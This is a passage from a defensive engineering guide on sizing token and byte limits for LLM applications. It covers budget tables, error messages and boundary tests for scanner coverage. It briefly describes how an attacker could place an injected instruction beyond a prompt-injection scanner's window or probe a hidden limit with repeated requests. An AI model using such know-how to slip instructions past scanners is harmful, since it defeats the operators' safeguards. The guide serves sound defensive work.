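In *GENSEC04-BP02 Sanitize and validate user inputs to foundation models*, AWS asks for character and token limits on prompts but doesn't say what to do when a prompt exceeds them. In its post on context window overflow, AWS tells developers to reject a request if the prompt and expected output together would exceed the limit.

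The law firm can still split long contracts. Each part can meet a strict limit, and the application can reject a document that needs too many parts.

### A procedure for setting limits

A developer can set limits in five steps:

1. Measure legitimate inputs from each source, in the main model's tokens. Include the lengths of files that the present system rejects, or the old limit will make long documents look rarer than they are.
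2. Start from the context window, or a smaller total if the application doesn't need all of it. Subtract the system prompt, tool definitions, output reserve and a margin for counting error.
3. Divide the remaining tokens among the sources of untrusted text, so that a long tool result can't take the space that the contract needs.
4. Check bytes early, with a limit high enough for legitimate text in every supported language.
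5. Count tokens again once the application has assembled the final prompt, and don't send the request if it is over the limit.

OWASP's AI Exchange similarly says developers can base rate limits on usage data or a theoretical workload. For image-recognition systems, the Japanese annex recommends basing filter thresholds on how long normal inputs take to process. It also advises designers to allow for maximum as well as average delay and resource use.

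Suppose the longest of 300 representative contracts is 140,000 tokens. The firm can then be about 95 percent confident that no more than 1 percent of similar contracts are longer. It sets the limit for a single-pass review at 150,000 tokens, or 375 pages.

The second column applies the procedure to an online shop's support bot, using the same model. Nearly all customer messages are under 200 tokens, and the longest legitimate one is 900.

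| Tokens reserved for | Contract assistant | Support bot |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and tool definitions | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Output | 8,000 | 500 |
| Counting error | 4,000 | 500 |
| Uploaded document | 150,000 | None accepted |
| User's current message | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Earlier turns | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| Tool results or help articles | 12,000 | 2,500 |
| Total | 200,000 | 10,000 |

The bot needs only 5 percent of the model's context window. At GPT-6 Astra's standard price, the bot's largest permitted input costs 9 cents, while one that filled the window would cost about $2. A single limit based on the model's window would suit the contract assistant but allow needless spending on the bot.

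The early byte limit can be much looser than the token limits, since it only has to stop enormous inputs. The firm's 385,000 tokens take about 1.5 MB in English but can take about 3.5 MB in Hindi with OpenAI's o200k_base vocabulary, so a byte limit based on English would reject some acceptable documents. The 4 MB limit from the earlier example allows both.

The scanner also has to be fast enough. A 385,000-token contract makes 837 chunks with the 510-token size and 50-token overlap used earlier, so the scanner would have to process 28 chunks per second to finish within a 30-second time limit.

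A message's language also affects whether it fits the bot's limit. Based on the o200k_base counts reported earlier, a complaint that takes 100 tokens in English would take about 1,370 in Santali, so the bot would reject it. The shop should measure messages in each language it supports and raise the limit if necessary.

Several products offer early length checks. Cloudflare's *Token counting* describes a service that estimates each prompt's length and can block long prompts before they reach the application. PromptGate's *Content Length* describes a filter that counts characters, and recommends combining a generous character cap, such as 100,000, with a token cap that assumes about four characters per token. Since that ratio is wrong for many languages, the token estimate works only as an early filter.

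Some tools also count with a fixed tokenizer. Protect AI's *Token Limit Scanner* uses OpenAI's tiktoken, which would give the wrong count for Claude. The *Input Length Limit Guardrail* in Drupal, an open-source website system, counts characters by default. It can count tokens instead, with GPT-4 as the default tokenizer model.

Drupal's default limit of 5,000 characters, about 1,250 tokens of English, is close to what the bot needs, but by default it applies only to the last user message. A customer could send forty messages just under the limit, and the guardrail would accept each one while the conversation grew to about 50,000 tokens. Drupal's option to count the whole conversation would prevent this, as would the bot's separate allowance for earlier turns.

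### What an error message should reveal

AWS advises operators to tell users that an input is too long without disclosing the limit, because a detailed message could help an attacker work out the size of the context window or system prompt. If the law firm's assistant reported a total of 197,000 tokens, someone who knew that the contract had 195,000 could infer that the system prompt had 2,000. AWS accepts more detailed errors during development but wants developers to suppress them before production.

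Drupal's default message, by contrast, gives both the input's length and the maximum. marcus_johansson proposed the guardrail in *Add Input Length Limit guardrail plugin against DoW attacks* partly to prevent denial of wallet, so the visible limit is part of a security control. The MCP Security Standard's *MCP-INPUT-02 — Input Bounds Enforcement*, an early draft for software that connects models to tools, also says an error should identify which limit the input exceeded.

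Hiding the exact limit provides little protection. An attacker can find a limit anywhere between 0 and 200,000 tokens in at most 18 requests by repeatedly halving the range, and providers publish their models' context windows. Hiding it also means that a lawyer whose contract is "too long" has to guess whether to remove ten pages or a hundred.

The application can tell users how long their input is and what the limit is without revealing the system prompt's size. It could report that a message has 1,200 tokens and the limit is 1,000. For a contract, page counts would be easier to understand. These limits should be fixed, round numbers. If the limit were instead whatever space remained in the context window, adding 300 tokens to the system prompt would visibly lower it by 300.

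The total request size, the system prompt's length and the scanner's thresholds should appear only in the operator's logs. Even if the scanning window is secret, an attacker could put an instruction beyond it by chance, so secrecy can't make up for incomplete coverage.

### Tests at each boundary

Developers need to test lengths just below, at and just above every limit. LatticeFlow AI's approximation is too coarse for this, so they need to count the test documents' tokens exactly with the main model's tokenizer. If the provider offers only an estimate, the test lengths on each side of a limit should differ from it by at least the estimate's possible error.

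The following tests assume that the law firm reviews contracts of up to 150,000 tokens in one pass, splits longer ones into at most four parts, and rejects anything over 385,000 tokens. The input limit for an assembled request is 188,000 tokens after the output reserve and counting margin are subtracted.

| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Contracts of 149,999, 150,000 and 150,001 tokens | One pass for the first two; two parts for the third |
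| Contracts of 384,999, 385,000 and 385,001 tokens | Four parts for the first two; rejection of the third, with no call to the model |
| Assembled requests of 187,999, 188,000 and 188,001 tokens | The application sends the first two and blocks the third |
| Extracted text one byte below, at and above 4 MB | The first two reach the token count; the third doesn't |
| Bot messages of 999, 1,000 and 1,001 tokens | The bot answers the first two and rejects the third with the limit stated |
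| English, Hindi and Santali texts with equal token counts | The same result for all three |
| A Hindi text that passes the byte check but exceeds the token limit | Splitting or rejection, according to its token count |
| Harmless markers at the start, middle and end of an accepted contract | All three appear in the text that the scanner read and in the request to the model |
| The same markers in a contract that the application splits | Each marker appears in at least one part, and the scanner has read every part |
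| The same markers in a system that truncates | Scanner and model receive the same markers, and the notice identifies the missing section |
| A term defined on page 10 and used on page 400 | The review applies the definition, or warns that it couldn't check links between parts |
| A tool result over 12,000 tokens | The application handles the excess as configured, and the contract stays whole |
| A short message after a conversation that has used up its allowance | The application shortens the history or asks for a new session, and keeps the system prompt |
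| A scanner that takes longer than 30 seconds | The firm holds the contract, sends nothing to the main model and logs the scan as incomplete |

In the marker tests, developers should check the logged text instead of asking the model which markers it received, because a model can overlook one. A marker can be a meaningless code on its own line. It doesn't have to resemble an attack, since the test measures coverage, not whether the scanner recognises injections.

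The support bot also needs a timeout test. If its scanner takes too long, the bot should tell the customer to try again and send nothing to the main model. Once the scanner recovers, the customer's original message should go through normally.

Rejecting an oversized input should take little time and computation. The MCP draft calls for rejection in under 100 milliseconds, without using resources in proportion to the input's size. A developer can test this by comparing how long the application takes to reject a file slightly above the upload limit and one ten times as large. If the larger file takes much longer, the application is probably reading all of it before checking its size.

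These tests need repeating after any change to the model, tokenizer, system prompt or file-extraction software. A new tokenizer alone could change the result of every token-count test near a limit.

### Choosing a response

The choice depends mainly on whether the sender can supply a shorter input and whether part of the text is enough for the task.

| Oversized input | Can the sender shorten it? | Is part of it enough? | Response |
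|---|---|---|---|
| File over the byte limit | Sometimes | No | Reject it before counting tokens |
| Customer's message to the support bot | Yes | No | Reject it and state the limit |
| Contract that needs a full review | Rarely | No | Use a larger window if available; otherwise split it, up to a maximum number of parts |
| Contract with one specific question | Rarely | Often | Retrieve the relevant passages and name them in the answer |
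| Ranked search results | No | Usually | Keep whole results, best first, up to the allowance |
| Tool result with many records | Yes, with a narrower request | Sometimes | Request fewer; otherwise cut between records and report how many are missing |
| Earlier conversation | No | Usually | Compact or drop old turns, and keep standing instructions outside the summary |
| Document whose scan is incomplete | No | No | Hold it until the scan finishes or a person has checked it |
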